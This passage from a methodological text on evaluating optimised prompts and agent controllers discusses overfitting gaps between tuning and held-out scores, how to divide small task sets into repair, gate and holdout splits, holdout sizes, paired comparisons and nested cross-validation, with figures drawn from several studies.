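The gap varies from 0.034 to 0.160 between searches, but this variation is not evidence for either luck or memorised answers as the cause. Lumer and colleagues also argue that a gap due to memorised content would not vary this much. However, the three gaps have a standard deviation of 0.065, which is what sampling 24 questions would produce if the true gap were the same in every search.

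They deleted the answer key but ran the shortened prompts on held-out questions, which the key did not cover. On 100 of these questions, the reward was 0.684 with the original prompts, 0.731 with the shortened ones and 0.767 with the full ones. The 0.036 difference between the full and shortened prompts may be noise (its interval runs from −0.021 to 0.096), or it may come from two worked citation examples that they deleted along with the key. Running the full and shortened prompts ten times each on the 24 training questions would have been a better test of memorisation. The comparison would concern only those 24 questions, so luck in which questions were chosen would not matter.

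Memorised answers may well raise accuracy on other tasks. In the legal test where the optimiser saw the same 64 questions used for scoring, the model answered 61 correctly with the tuned prompt. That was 14 more (22 points) than when the optimiser had not seen them, and the optimiser had only two rounds, too few for luck to explain a gap that large. The model had been getting nearly a third of these yes/no questions wrong and could not look up the answers, whereas the research agent could search for its answers and usually found them.

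### Seventeen prompts with little copied text

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* measures the gap with little memorisation involved, because the optimiser's instructions forbade reusing any example's scenario, even in paraphrase. Across the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on the validation examples, which also guided the optimiser, and 5.2 points on the test examples.

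The average gap is small, at 2.7 points, and its standard error is about 2 points, judging by the spread among the 17 runs. These results alone would not rule out an average gap of zero. In individual runs, the test gain ranged from 18 points below the validation gain to 9.5 points above it.

Three runs rose in tuning and fell on the test set:

| Benchmark | Model | Validation change (points) | Test change (points) |
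|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 |
| Hearsay, a test of US evidence law | GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 |
| Computer security questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | GPT-4o-mini | +8.0 | −1.5 |

The validation gains were misleading, but the tuned prompts may not have been worse than the originals, because each drop in test accuracy is a net loss of only one correct answer.

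The largest gap, 18 points, was on the hearsay questions with GPT-4.1 Mini. Tuning the prompt raised the validation score from 19 to 24 out of 25, but the test score only from 35 to 36 out of 49. The tuned prompt gave sensible general advice, including a six-step procedure for deciding whether a statement is hearsay, and shared no eight-word sequence with the benchmark. The research agent had a smaller gap of 12 points (0.123 on its scale), even though an answer key filled nearly half of its text.

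Ten further runs with GPT-4o-mini used the same hearsay examples and continued from the same first-round prompt, which had cut the validation score from 68% to 44%. After two more rounds, the runs scored on average 3.6 points higher than the original prompt on validation but 5.5 points lower on the test set. This suggests that the gap was not just the result of one unlucky run, though runs that share a starting point and examples are much weaker evidence than ten independent runs would be.

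In six of the 17 runs, the test change was better than the validation change. On IFBench, which checks whether answers obey constraints such as word counts, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 14.3 points on validation and 23.8 on the test set. The new prompt told the model to list every constraint, plan its answer and check the draft. On PUPA, where the model must remove private details from a request before passing it on, the same model gained 23.3 points on validation and 26.3 on the test set. In both cases the original prompt lacked a procedure that nearly every task needed, and adding one raised scores on both splits.

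Noise makes such reversals look more remarkable than they are. The IFBench validation set had 14 examples, so a gain of 14.3 points corresponds to two examples, and one more would have raised the gain to 21.4 points.

These runs also allow a rough check on whether selection luck causes the gap. Eight of them returned the last round's prompt without comparing validation scores, so selection by score could not inflate their results. Their average gap was 4.3 points. The other nine returned the rewrite with the best validation score, and their average gap was 1.2 points. If selection luck caused the gap, the second group should have had the larger one. But with so few runs the difference is well within the noise, and the two groups used different models. The optimiser had also read the validation failures in both groups, so its edits may have fitted those examples even without selection by score.

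### A tie that hid a difference

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, three agents running on the same model (a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert) debate whether the evidence supports a claim. An optimiser rewrote their prompts in different orders. Two versions, one starting with the skeptic's prompt and the other with the domain expert's, each got 16 of 24 development examples right, one more than the original prompts. On the 120 held-out examples, the skeptic-first version scored 59.2% and the expert-first version scored 50.8%.

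Both versions gained 4.2 points on the development split, but on the held-out split the skeptic-first version gained 5.8 points and the other lost 2.5. Exactly one of the two versions was right on ten held-out examples, and it was the skeptic-first version every time. Two equally good prompts would differ this one-sidedly only about once in 500 comparisons. That figure overstates the evidence for a real difference, because these were the best and worst of seven alternatives, which form 21 possible pairs. Repeated runs of the original prompts also varied by about 3.3 points.

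The skeptic-first version changed the skeptic's instructions in a way that applies to any claim. The skeptic was now supposed to accept valid paraphrases and, when evidence was missing, to call a claim unsupported instead of abstaining. This version correctly answered seven held-out examples on which the original had abstained, and got none wrong that the original had got right. On a second set of 120 examples, it gained 5.0 points. The development set was too small for this change to score higher than one that did not transfer.

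### A tuned prompt far below the original

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much larger loss. Singh ran a reimplementation of GEPA with GPT-4o-mini on 30 multi-step arithmetic training problems. Over five runs, the tuned prompts averaged 34.0% on 50 test problems, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. A fixed prompt written by hand for mathematics scored 70.0%. Singh attributes the drop to overfitting, since a cluster of similar failures among so few training problems can push the prompt towards a narrow strategy.

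The fall of 28 points makes the optimistic bias look larger than it was, because the tuned score was never high. In the one run with published training scores, the model solved 33.3% of the training problems with the original prompt and 40.0% with the tuned one. Reporting 40.0% would have overstated the average test result by only 6 points.

The original prompt's training score of 33.3%, or 10 of 30 problems, is strangely low given its test score of 62.4%. A prompt that solves 62.4% of problems like these would solve 10 or fewer out of 30 about once in a thousand tries. Either the training problems were much harder than the test problems, or the scoring differed between the two stages. The paper also marks some other training figures as needing verification, because no whole number of problems out of 30 gives 41.7%.

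Selection luck is a poor explanation for the fall. A prompt that is truly 28 points worse than the original would need extraordinary luck to beat it on the same 30 problems, and would need that luck in run after run. Singh also found no such fall elsewhere. On logic puzzles, the tuned and original prompts both scored 79.2%, and with Llama 3.1 8B the tuned arithmetic prompts averaged 71.1%, against about 70% for the original. OPRO, an older optimiser that shows the model only earlier prompts and their scores, returned the original prompt unchanged every time. The arithmetic result is therefore a poor estimate of how far tuned scores exceed true ones, though it is a good reason to run the original prompt on held-out tasks as well.

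### Two sets of clinical notes with the same result

The gap can be too small to see with larger sets and less tuning. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) used three differently worded prompts to extract the same information from hospital discharge summaries. The model answered yes, no or not documented for each of 17 items, such as whether the patient had kidney injury. Murin adjusted the prompts using 150 notes, locked them, and ran them once on another 150.

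Cohen's kappa measures how much two prompts agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The median kappa was 0.70 on both the tuning notes and the holdout, 0.66 on 1,000 other notes, and 0.65 on 5,000.

This is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks. Kappa measures whether the prompts agree with one another, and they can agree on a wrong answer. Nobody had labelled the notes, so there were no correct answers to memorise. An automatic loop rewrote only one of the three prompts and stopped after two iterations, so there was little selection. The loop was also designed to reduce the number of cases in which that prompt systematically disagreed with the other two, rather than to raise kappa. That number fell from 547 to 75 on the tuning notes. Counting those cases on the holdout notes would show whether the reduction lasted,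 but the main results do not include that count. Murin's result does show that a prompt can be rewritten twice on 150 notes without disturbing a broad measure of consistency.

### How much a short prompt can overfit

Theory offers a more general reason to expect small gaps, at least for short prompts. The guarantee for a fixed list of $k$ candidates divides its allowed failure probability $\delta$ equally among them. The shares need not be equal, and the list need not be short. Let $P(h)$ be the probability that some language model would write the prompt $h$, with that model chosen before anyone looks at the tasks. If every possible prompt gets a share $\delta P(h)$, the shares still add up to no more than $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all prompts at once,

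$$\text{true error}(h) \le \text{measured error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Because the bound covers every prompt in advance, it holds however the developer arrived at $h$, even if they spent a month reading failures and trying again. The penalty in the bound depends only on how improbable the final prompt is, so it is small for a short, natural prompt and large for a long one full of odd details.

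The bound also shows why short prompts cannot memorise much. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tuned prompts for detecting hate speech, and one search returned "Is this hate speech?" Given a sentence describing the task, their language model assigned this prompt a probability of about one in 37 million, or 25 bits of information. That is too little to store the answers to 75 yes/no tasks, which would take 75 bits.

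Madras and colleagues used a more elaborate bound of the same family, and their optimiser minimised the bound instead of the measured error. With 150 to 300 examples, the best result guaranteed an error below 46.8% at 90% confidence, while the prompt's measured test error was 11.2%. That guarantee is only slightly better than the 50% error of a coin flip, so it has little practical use, but many such bounds exceed 100% and rule nothing out. Earlier, in 2023, Akinwande and colleagues obtained bounds within a few points of the test error for image-classification prompts, using far more data (about 10,000 examples in one case).

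The experiment also includes a prompt tuned for accuracy alone, a 30-word question listing race, religion and other characteristics. Its error was 8.7% on the tuning examples and 14.1% on the test set. A simple handwritten question had an error of 17.5% to 20% on the tuning examples and 14.5% on the test set. The tuned prompt's advantage therefore fell from 9 to 11 points in tuning to 0.4 points on the test set. The short prompt found by minimising the bound beat the handwritten one by 4 to 7 points in tuning and by 3.3 points on the test set. The intervals for all the test results overlap, so it is not certain which prompt is best, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

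The bound is uninformative for a typical agent's prompts. Even the 30-word question had a bound above 100%. On 75 tasks, the square root in the simple version reaches 1 when $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about 150. At that question's rate of 2.8 per word, a prompt reaches this value at about 55 words, and the research agent's tuned prompts totalled 3,611 words. Long prompts may still generalise well, as IFBench's checking procedure did, but they are long enough to contain an answer key, and the theory cannot rule one out.

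### Where the large gaps occur

The large gaps mostly come from optimisers that proposed several rewrites and kept one based on results from two or three dozen tasks. These include the research agent, the hearsay prompts and the clinical-note judges of Fox and colleagues. The large gaps do not all involve copied answers. Gaps also tend to be larger where the apparent gain is larger. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the ten edited MMLU prompts gained 2.9 points in tuning and 2.6 on the test set, while the seven prompts for other benchmarks gained 15.0 points in tuning and 8.9 on the test set. This is partly because a lucky tuning score raises both the apparent gain and the gap.

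Small gaps have more varied causes. Murin's loop made few changes and used 150 notes. The MMLU prompts had little apparent gain to begin with, so little could disappear. The IFBench and skeptic prompts corrected a fault that affected many tasks, so most of the gain the developer saw was real. Some small gaps, like some large ones, are due to chance in small samples.

Averages over several runs are more informative. The average gap was 0.3 points for the MMLU prompts, 6.1 for the other benchmarks in the same study, 10.6 for the research agent and 11.3 for the coding agents in *AgentSWE*. A developer who tunes on a few dozen tasks has little reason to assume a gap near the low end of that range, unless they made few edits or the prompt is very short.

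## How to divide a small set of tasks

Developers can keep the gap out of the reported score, even if they cannot predict its size, by assigning each task to one of three splits before the first run. Zhao and colleagues call these the repair split, for finding and fixing failures; the gate split, for accepting or rejecting candidates; and the scorecard split, or holdout, for one final score. Other groups call the same sets training, development (or validation) and test, as in *ActiveSaddler* (2026).

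### What leaks when two jobs share tasks

If the same tasks are used for repair and for the gate, the developer tests each rule on the failure that prompted it. A rule for foreign-currency refunds will probably pass whether or not it helps any other customer, so the gate accepts narrow edits. The holdout score is still fair, but the pipeline it measures may be worse. If the gate tasks are also used for the reported score, that score includes the luck that helped the winning version get selected. If repair tasks are used for the reported score, it also includes the benefit of every rule written for them.

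Keeping the scorecard split separate from the repair and gate splits keeps the reported number fair. Separating the repair and gate splits from each other mostly helps the pipeline, so a developer with too few tasks for three splits should merge those two before changing the scorecard split.

A validation set used to choose among versions can also leak information gradually through the feedback it gives. *VERSE* (2026) tunes a coding agent's controller on 110 training tasks and chooses among versions on 50 validation tasks. The optimiser never sees the contents of the validation tasks, but after each round it receives the pass rate, the identifiers of the tasks that its last edit fixed or broke, whether each change held on a rerun, and how often its code raised errors. This feedback reveals far more than the pass rate alone. The paper acknowledges that validation accuracy can overstate test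 accuracy for this reason, and takes its 108 test tasks from a later monthly release.

Using the gate often doesn't necessarily make the pipeline worse. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, an optimiser gained 14.9 points on held-out retail tasks when it used the gate in every round and 12.9 points when it used the gate only at the end. The difference is well within the noise.

A gate that is too small may do more damage. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. In three comparisons, the evolved controllers changed the test score by +1.2, 0 and −1.4 points, an average of about zero, although the same method had raised scores on the tasks used for tuning. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the training tasks, but the 10-task gate may have contributed.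 If two versions differ by 8 points in true accuracy and disagree on a fifth of tasks, a gate of that size will select the worse one more than a quarter of the time.

### The Airbnb study and its unlucky case

Zhao and colleagues at Airbnb tested the three-way split on a larger scale. They used BFCL, a test of function calling, and two simulated customer-service benchmarks, retail and telecom. Each BFCL run had 100 repair tasks, 100 gate tasks and 600 scorecard tasks. Retail and telecom have only 114 tasks each, which the team divided into 20 repair, 20 gate and 74 scorecard tasks. They divided each benchmark in four ways and ran each optimiser up to four times on each division. In retail and telecom, the four repair sets did not overlap, so each one simulated a new batch of customer complaints.

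They call the gain over the original agent on the scorecard "lift". An average lift can hide bad runs, so they also estimate what a developer would get in an unlucky case. Suppose a budget $B$ pays for $N$ runs of an optimiser. The developer makes those runs, keeps the pipeline with the highest gate score, and gets its lift $L_B$ on new tasks. The measure is the 5th percentile of that lift:

$$\text{RelLift}_{95}(B) = Q_{0.05}(L_B).$$

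To estimate it, Zhao and colleagues drew $N$ of their completed runs at random, picked the one with the best gate score, and recorded its scorecard lift. They repeated this 5,000 times. They did not use the scorecard to choose the run, so a run that did well on the scorecard by luck raises the measure only if it also had the best gate score among the $N$ drawn.

| Optimiser | What it may edit | Mean lift | Best run | Worst batch | RelLift₉₅ |
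|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | prompt | 4.7 | 23.0 | −13.5 | −0.4 |
| Hill climbing | prompt and code, no limits | 3.2 | 23.0 | −13.5 | −1.2 |
| MIPROv2 | prompt | 6.1 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| MIPROv2 | prompt and limited code | 8.3 | 19.5 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| PRISM | prompt | 1.8 | 12.2 | −9.5 | −5.4 |
| PRISM | prompt and limited code | 14.9 | 21.6 | 5.4 | 10.1 |

The figures are points of lift on retail. MIPROv2 is an established prompt optimiser. PRISM, the team's own optimiser, groups failures by cause and selects a prompt or code change for each group. "Worst batch" is the lowest mean lift among the four divisions.

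Hill climbing found the best single pipeline, which gained 17 tasks out of 74, but it also tied for the worst batch, which lost 10 tasks on average. That loss is severe because the original agent solved only 18.2% of tasks, where a retail task counts as solved only if the agent succeeds in all four trials.

The size of the gate explains much of this. The hill-climber keeps one version at a time and accepts an edit whenever the pass rate on 20 gate tasks rises, so one extra success is enough. The original agent succeeded in 47.6% of single trials, roughly what we would expect if the tasks' success probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. With that spread and one trial per task, an unchanged agent would beat its own previous gate score about 42% of the time. An edit that lowered the true pass rate by 10 points would still be accepted about one time in six. The hill-climber made up to ten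 of these decisions in a run, each building on the last, so some runs accumulated good edits and others accumulated harmful ones.

On BFCL, where the gate had 100 tasks, every run of every optimiser improved on the original agent. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because BFCL also has less random variation between runs, and a single success counts as a pass.

The worst cases could be worse than the table suggests. Zhao and colleagues dropped runs in which more than half of the attempts on repair tasks crashed or ran out of time, turns or tokens. They treated these as server failures, but a badly broken controller could cause the same failures. The 5th percentiles also rest on at most 16 runs per optimiser, and any two of the 74-task scorecards share at least 34 tasks.

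### Why a controller can overfit in more ways than a prompt

Controller code runs every time, while a line in a prompt affects the outcome only through the model, which may not follow it. The code can test for a particular order number, return a stored answer, or skip the model entirely, as the controller with the table of household objects did. It can also break tasks that used to work, for instance by changing what a tool call means.

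Zhao and colleagues limited most of their optimisers to three kinds of code edit at the point where the agent calls a tool. The code could correct a bad call, block it, or check that an earlier step had taken place. One retail agent kept attaching an item from one order to another. PRISM wrote code that recorded which items belonged to which order, using the agent's earlier lookups, and returned an error naming the right order. This code contains no customer's data and would work on any order.

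Without the limits, PRISM's mean lift fell from 14.9 to 4.7 points on retail and from 14.2 to 6.5 on BFCL. Its worst retail batch went from a gain of 5.4 points to a loss of 4.7. When the hill-climber, which had no limits in the main test, could edit code, it did better on BFCL but worse on retail and telecom.

These results support limiting the edits, but they don't show that the limits work by preventing memorisation. The condition inside each permitted edit can be any program, so an optimiser could still write one that matches only a single task. Much of the benefit may come from ruling out edits that break the agent's normal flow. Comparing each version's lift on the gate with its lift on the scorecard would help separate the two explanations, because a memorised fix would help only on tasks the optimiser had used.

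Another way to avoid the problem is to use a much smaller controller. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller that decides when a cheap model should get advice from a stronger one. The controller distinguishes 24 situations and makes one yes-or-no choice in each, so it has at most $2^{24}$ possible policies. Choosing among them takes at most 24 bits, about as much information as the short hate-speech prompt contains. The paper uses 50, 27 and 20 tasks from three benchmarks for training and 50, 50 and 40 others for testing, with no separate gate. Omitting the gate seems reasonable because the controller is so small and the paper averages the results of three training runs instead of keeping the best one.

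### Keeping related tasks together

When tasks come in related groups, the developer should assign each whole group to one split rather than randomly assigning individual tasks. If five questions concern one document, a random split will usually put some of them in the repair split and others in the holdout, and a rule written for that document will then raise the holdout score. Fox and colleagues, for example, assigned whole consultations to splits.

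It can be hard to see how tasks should be grouped into families. Qiu used mathematics problems built from 250 templates, which came from 100 original questions. Each question had an easier and a harder template, and half had a third. Qiu first divided the templates at random within each difficulty level, so no template appeared in both the pilot set and the held-out pool. But 28 to 37 of the original questions in the pilot set also appeared in the held-out pool, through a template of another difficulty. The pilot set contained about 35 different questions, so nearly all of them had leaked.

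Qiu then redid the split by original question. Qiu had used the pilot set to predict how much scores would vary between samples of problems. The predictions hardly changed for ordinary accuracy, but they did change for a looser measure that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. In the hardest case, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 80% of the time under the leaky split and 76% under the clean one. Part of that small change may be due to the clean pilot having fewer distinct questions. The same mistake could distort a prompt developer's results much more, because a tuned prompt can contain a worked solution to each question, while Qiu's pilot supplied only a few summary numbers.

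Which tasks to keep in the same split depends on what the pipeline will be used on. If a coding agent will work on new repositories, the developer should keep each repository in one split. If it will work on the same repositories for years, dividing each repository's tasks between the splits gives a fairer estimate. Murin excluded earlier hospital admissions from each later sample and checked for overlap when building the splits. Someone studying new patients would also need to keep all of each patient's admissions in the same split.

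Families also make a holdout less informative than its size suggests. If a holdout has $n$ tasks in families of $m$, and $r$ is the correlation between results within a family, it is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

unrelated tasks. For variants of one mathematics template, Qiu estimated $r = 0.74$, so 25 tasks in five families of five are worth about 6. For software issues from one repository, $r$ was only 0.037, and the same 25 tasks are worth about 22.

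### How large a holdout has to be

The standard error gives the size directly. To get a 95% interval that extends a distance $h$ either side of the score, a developer needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

unrelated tasks. At 70% accuracy that is 81 tasks for ±10 points and 323 for ±5. A holdout of 25 gives ±18 points, and the 74-task scorecards in the Airbnb study would give about ±10 at the same accuracy.

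These sizes are for measuring the accuracy of one pipeline. A developer who mainly wants to know whether a new version beats the old one can run both on the same tasks, which often takes fewer tasks. Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, don't show which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, therefore bases its calculations on the fraction $d$ of tasks where exactly one version succeeds. The variance of the gain measured on $n$ tasks is about $d/n$, so comparing two versions that seldom disagree takes fewer tasks.

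For a true gain of $\delta$, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

Suppose tuning raises accuracy from 65% to 75% and the two versions disagree on 20% of tasks. Detecting this gain takes about 150 tasks if both versions run on the same ones, but about 326 per version if each runs on its own set. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar reduction for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, where the unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as the paired one.

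Kotawala also warns that users of some common calculators, which are meant for separate samples, may multiply the answer by one minus the correlation to adjust for pairing. In a comparison of 65% with 60% at a correlation of 0.30, this shortcut gives 515 tasks instead of the correct 1,028.

On very small holdouts, counting the tasks that only one version solves is more reliable than using the formula. If the two versions are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favor either one. Five in the same direction give a two-sided p-value of 0.063 and six give 0.031, so a significant result at the 5% level takes at least six. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) points out that 60 tasks can therefore show a significant gain only if the observed gain is at least 10 points. A true gain of 5 points would reach that threshold only 7.9% of the time, even if the new version still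 solved every task the old one did. An 80% chance of a significant gain would take 157 tasks. With a 25-task holdout, the observed gain must be at least 24 points.

Sethi also suggests counting the holdout tasks that the old version fails, which takes almost no work. An edit that only repairs failures cannot help on more tasks than that, so if the old version fails fewer than six, no such edit can produce a significant gain. Sethi's own experiment had this problem in one test of a controller that replaces doubtful answers, where the original model had made only four errors.

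### When the holdout would be tiny

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a practical response to these limits. Its developer trusted the 19-case holdout, used holdouts of four to eight cases only as a warning of possible problems, and used no holdout for suites of fewer than 20 cases. For those suites, the developer relied on automatic checks of each edit and on a language model that judged whether the edit was general.

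Trusting a gain of two cases on a 19-case holdout seems too generous. Even if the new prompt broke nothing, two changed results would both go the same way half the time by chance. The caution about smaller holdouts is right. Under the counting rule, a holdout of four or five cases cannot show a significant improvement, even if the new prompt fixes every one.

Even a tiny holdout can reveal a large drop in pass rate. One edit in the same project cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. At least two of four held-out cases would fail 89% of the time at the lower rate, compared with 6% at the higher rate. But the developer's loop reruns the training cases after every edit and would catch most large drops there, so the four held-out cases help only when the training cases don't show the drop.

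A developer with 15 tasks who only needs to choose the next edit can therefore justify skipping the holdout, but will have no fair accuracy to report. The automatic checks can't replace a holdout, because they only cap the number of edits and new examples and reject prompts that no longer parse. They can't detect when a prompt was chosen because it scored well by luck. The same project shows how misleading a small tuning set can be. A prompt for grading code agreed with the reference scores on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning but on only 51.9% of all 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Part of that gap may come from the labels, because engineers scored 15 of the directories and a model scored the rest.

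The software for *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for fairness, labels any group of fewer than 25 test pairs "insufficient sample" and prints only an interval for it. When someone outside the team will read the result, reporting a small holdout this way seems better than dropping it. Nested cross-validation is another option for very small sets.

### How VeRO divided its small benchmarks

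In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) built a system of coding agents that improve other agents, and they had to divide five benchmarks of very different sizes.

| Benchmark | Training | Validation | Test | Reason for the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, multi-step questions | 50 | 87 | none | the official test set is private |
| GPQA, science questions | 98 | none | 100 | 98 questions over four fields seemed too few to split again |
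| MATH | 59 | 60 | 486 | follows earlier work; a large test set reduces noise |
| TAU-Bench retail | 100 | 20 | 115 | standard division |
| SimpleQA, factual questions | 46 | 45 | 80 | random division of 171 questions that three other models all failed |

The GAIA experiment used the same 87 tasks to choose the best version and to report its score. The optimiser had eight evaluations. Picking the best of eight equally good versions at around 15% accuracy could raise the reported score by up to about 5 points through luck. The largest average gain, from 7% to 26%, is much bigger than that, but three other set-ups gained only 4 to 7 points on average, and luck could explain much of those gains.

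On GPQA, Ursekar and colleagues chose the winner by its training score, so the same tasks were used for both repair and the gate. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting. The 100 test questions still give a fair score, so this compromise is safer than the one on GAIA.

In one run on MATH, validation accuracy rose from 78% to 92% on 60 problems, while the test score did not improve. A true gain of 14 points would almost certainly have shown up in the test score, which has a standard error of only about 1.5 points because the test set is large, with 486 problems. The initial 78% may also have been low by chance, since the same agent averaged 87% on the test problems.

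Testing requires few runs per task. Each test problem was run twice, once with the original agent and once with the winner, while a validation problem could be run up to eight times. Evaluating 60 validation problems eight times takes 480 runs, enough to run both versions on 240 test problems. When tasks are plentiful but runs are limited, most of the tasks should therefore go to the holdout. *HarnessCompass*, for example, held out 450 of 500 tasks. The division is harder to choose when tasks are scarce.

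In a separate experiment on TerminalBench-2, Ursekar and colleagues tuned and scored an agent on the same 89 tasks. Their best run raised the number solved from 27 to 33. One full evaluation cost about $180, which explains why they reused the tasks, but the result can't show how much of the six-task gain would carry over to new ones. The later experiment that split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into three parts showed no gain on held-out tasks.

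### The 100 tasks again

The developer in the running example tuned on splits A, B and C in turn, using each for both repair and gating, and kept the 25 tasks in D as a holdout. The table compares that plan with five others for the same 100 tasks.

| Repair | Gate | Holdout | Chance of meeting a fault that affects 5% of tasks | Chance the gate prefers the better version | 95% interval at 70% accuracy |
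|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75, in three rounds | same tasks | 25 | 98% | 82%, less for edits written for those tasks | ±18 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 92% | 82% | ±18 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 79% | 84% | ±14 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 72% | 82% | ±13 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 64% | 79% | ±12 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 40% | 72% | ±10 |

The gate column assumes two versions that differ by 8 points in true accuracy and disagree on 20% of tasks.

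If the developer plans to publish the accuracy, dividing the tasks into groups of 25, 25 and 50 is sensible. Split A becomes the repair split, B the gate, and C and D together the holdout. The interval shrinks from ±18 to ±13 points, and narrow rules no longer pass a test on the tasks they came from. However, the developer has fewer failures to learn from. In the original log, the developer could read 10 failures on A, 8 on B and 8 on C. Under this plan, the first version still fails 10 tasks on A, but after that the developer sees new kinds of failure only when an edit breaks something. A fault that affects one customer in twenty has a 28% chance of not appearing in any of A's 25 tasks.

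A 50/25/25 split suits a developer who mainly wants a better pipeline. It provides a clean gate and keeps most of the failures, but measures the result no more precisely than before. A 10/10/80 split gives a fairly precise measurement, but tuning probably hardly improves the pipeline. A 30/30/40 split lies between these. *BT-APE* uses it because its optimiser needs only a few examples to write from but compares gate scores at every step.

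None of these plans can reliably confirm a modest gain. Suppose tuning raises accuracy from 64% to 70%, and on 20% of tasks one version succeeds where the other fails. A 50-task holdout will then show a significant improvement at most about one time in six. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 430 tasks. The developer can still report the measured gain with its confidence interval, but the holdout probably won't settle whether tuning helped.

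The choice would change again if the tasks came in families. If the 100 tasks were 20 templates with five variants each, and the variants were as closely related as Qiu's, a 50-task holdout would give about as much information as 13 unrelated tasks, and its interval would widen to roughly ±25 points. Writing ten new templates would then help far more than moving tasks between splits.

The original plan also lets the developer tune on all 75 tasks and still get first-look scores on B, C and D, an advantage the table leaves out. In the earlier example, where accuracy rose from 60% to 70% over four versions, the average of those three scores had a typical error of 5.6 points, while a 50-task holdout has a standard error of 6.5 points. The first-look average is therefore a serious alternative to the holdout when the later edits are small. But two thirds of the average describes versions 2 and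 3, so if the last edit breaks something, most of the damage will not show. A 50-task holdout avoids this problem because every result comes from the version that the developer will use.

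## Estimating accuracy when the same tasks must serve twice

Holding out 50 of the developer's 100 tasks leaves only half for tuning, and the accuracy estimate still has an interval of ±13 points. Several methods are designed to get more from the same tasks. Most of them repeat the split many times, so that a task is used to choose the pipeline in some rounds and to measure it in others, but never both in the same round. Others keep a single hidden set and limit how much the developer can learn from its scores.

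### Nested cross-validation for a prompt optimiser

Nested cross-validation repeats the whole tuning procedure inside each training part and scores its result on the part left out. With an automatic prompt optimiser and 100 tasks, it goes like this:

1. Divide the tasks into five folds of 20, keeping related tasks together.
2. Set fold 1 aside. Start the optimiser from the original prompt, with no logs from earlier runs, and give it the other 80 tasks. It can divide those into repair and gate tasks as it likes.
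3. Run the prompt it returns on the 20 tasks in fold 1.
4. Do the same with each of the other folds set aside. This produces five prompts and 100 results.
5. Report the average of the 100 results.
6. Run the optimiser once more, on all 100 tasks, and deploy the prompt it returns.

That makes six tuning runs instead of one. If each run scores 20 candidates on every task it receives, the total is 10,100 task attempts, compared with 2,000 for a single run.

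The method takes even more computation for conventional classifiers, because the tuner inside each fold usually runs another cross-validation. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, count $K^2C + K + 1$ trained models for $K$ folds and $C$ settings. With 10 folds and the 610 settings in their experiments, that is 61,011 models. Most of this computation is unnecessary for prompts, which need no training. A fixed prompt gives the same result on a task whichever fold the task is in, so for a fixed list of prompts the developer can run each one once on every task and calculate the rest from those results. Only an optimiser that writes new prompts in response to results needs the extra runs.

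The average is taken over five prompts that nobody will deploy. It estimates the accuracy of the tuning procedure, $\theta$, rather than that of the final prompt. For the earlier tuner that chose between two prompts, the expected average would be about 72% even if the final run returned the 74% prompt. Tsamardinos and colleagues mention that students often ask which fold model to use, and the answer is none of them.

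The estimate also tends to be slightly low, because each run was tuned on 80 tasks and the final one on 100. But it uses every task for measurement. At 70% accuracy, its standard error is about 4.6 points, or somewhat more because the five prompts' tuning sets overlap.

### Why a person cannot repeat the tuning

A developer who tunes by hand with fold 1 held out reads the failures in folds 2 to 5. When they start again with fold 2 held out, they already know what goes wrong there, so the score on fold 2 no longer measures accuracy on unseen tasks. For example, a developer who has seen four refunds fail because of foreign currencies will write the refund rule again, even if none of the remaining tasks include such a refund.

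Five developers could each tune on a different set of 80 tasks without talking to one another. This would be valid, but the average would then describe a procedure that includes the choice of developer, and few teams have five developers available.

An automatic optimiser can also carry over knowledge of the tasks. If the developer rewrote its instructions after watching it fail on these tasks, or gave it a starting prompt already tuned on them, every fold is contaminated from the start. Each repeated run must use the optimiser and starting prompt as they were before anyone looked at the tasks. When a person does the tuning by hand, first-look scores are easier to obtain, because they don't require the person to forget tasks already seen.

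### A dispute about choosing classifiers

Nested cross-validation spread first in bioinformatics, where datasets are often tiny. Varma and Simon reported in 2006 that a tuned classifier's cross-validation score is biased, and proposed the nested version as an almost unbiased alternative. Tsamardinos and colleagues, who recount this history, had been using the same method since 2005.

In 2010 Cawley and Talbot showed that the bias can also lead to the wrong choice of classifier. In one example, they compared a classifier with a separate adjustable setting for every input variable to a simpler version with one setting for all of them. The flexible version looked better when the same cross-validation was used for both tuning and scoring. Under nested cross-validation, the simple version had a significantly lower error on 7 of 13 datasets, and the flexible version on only one.

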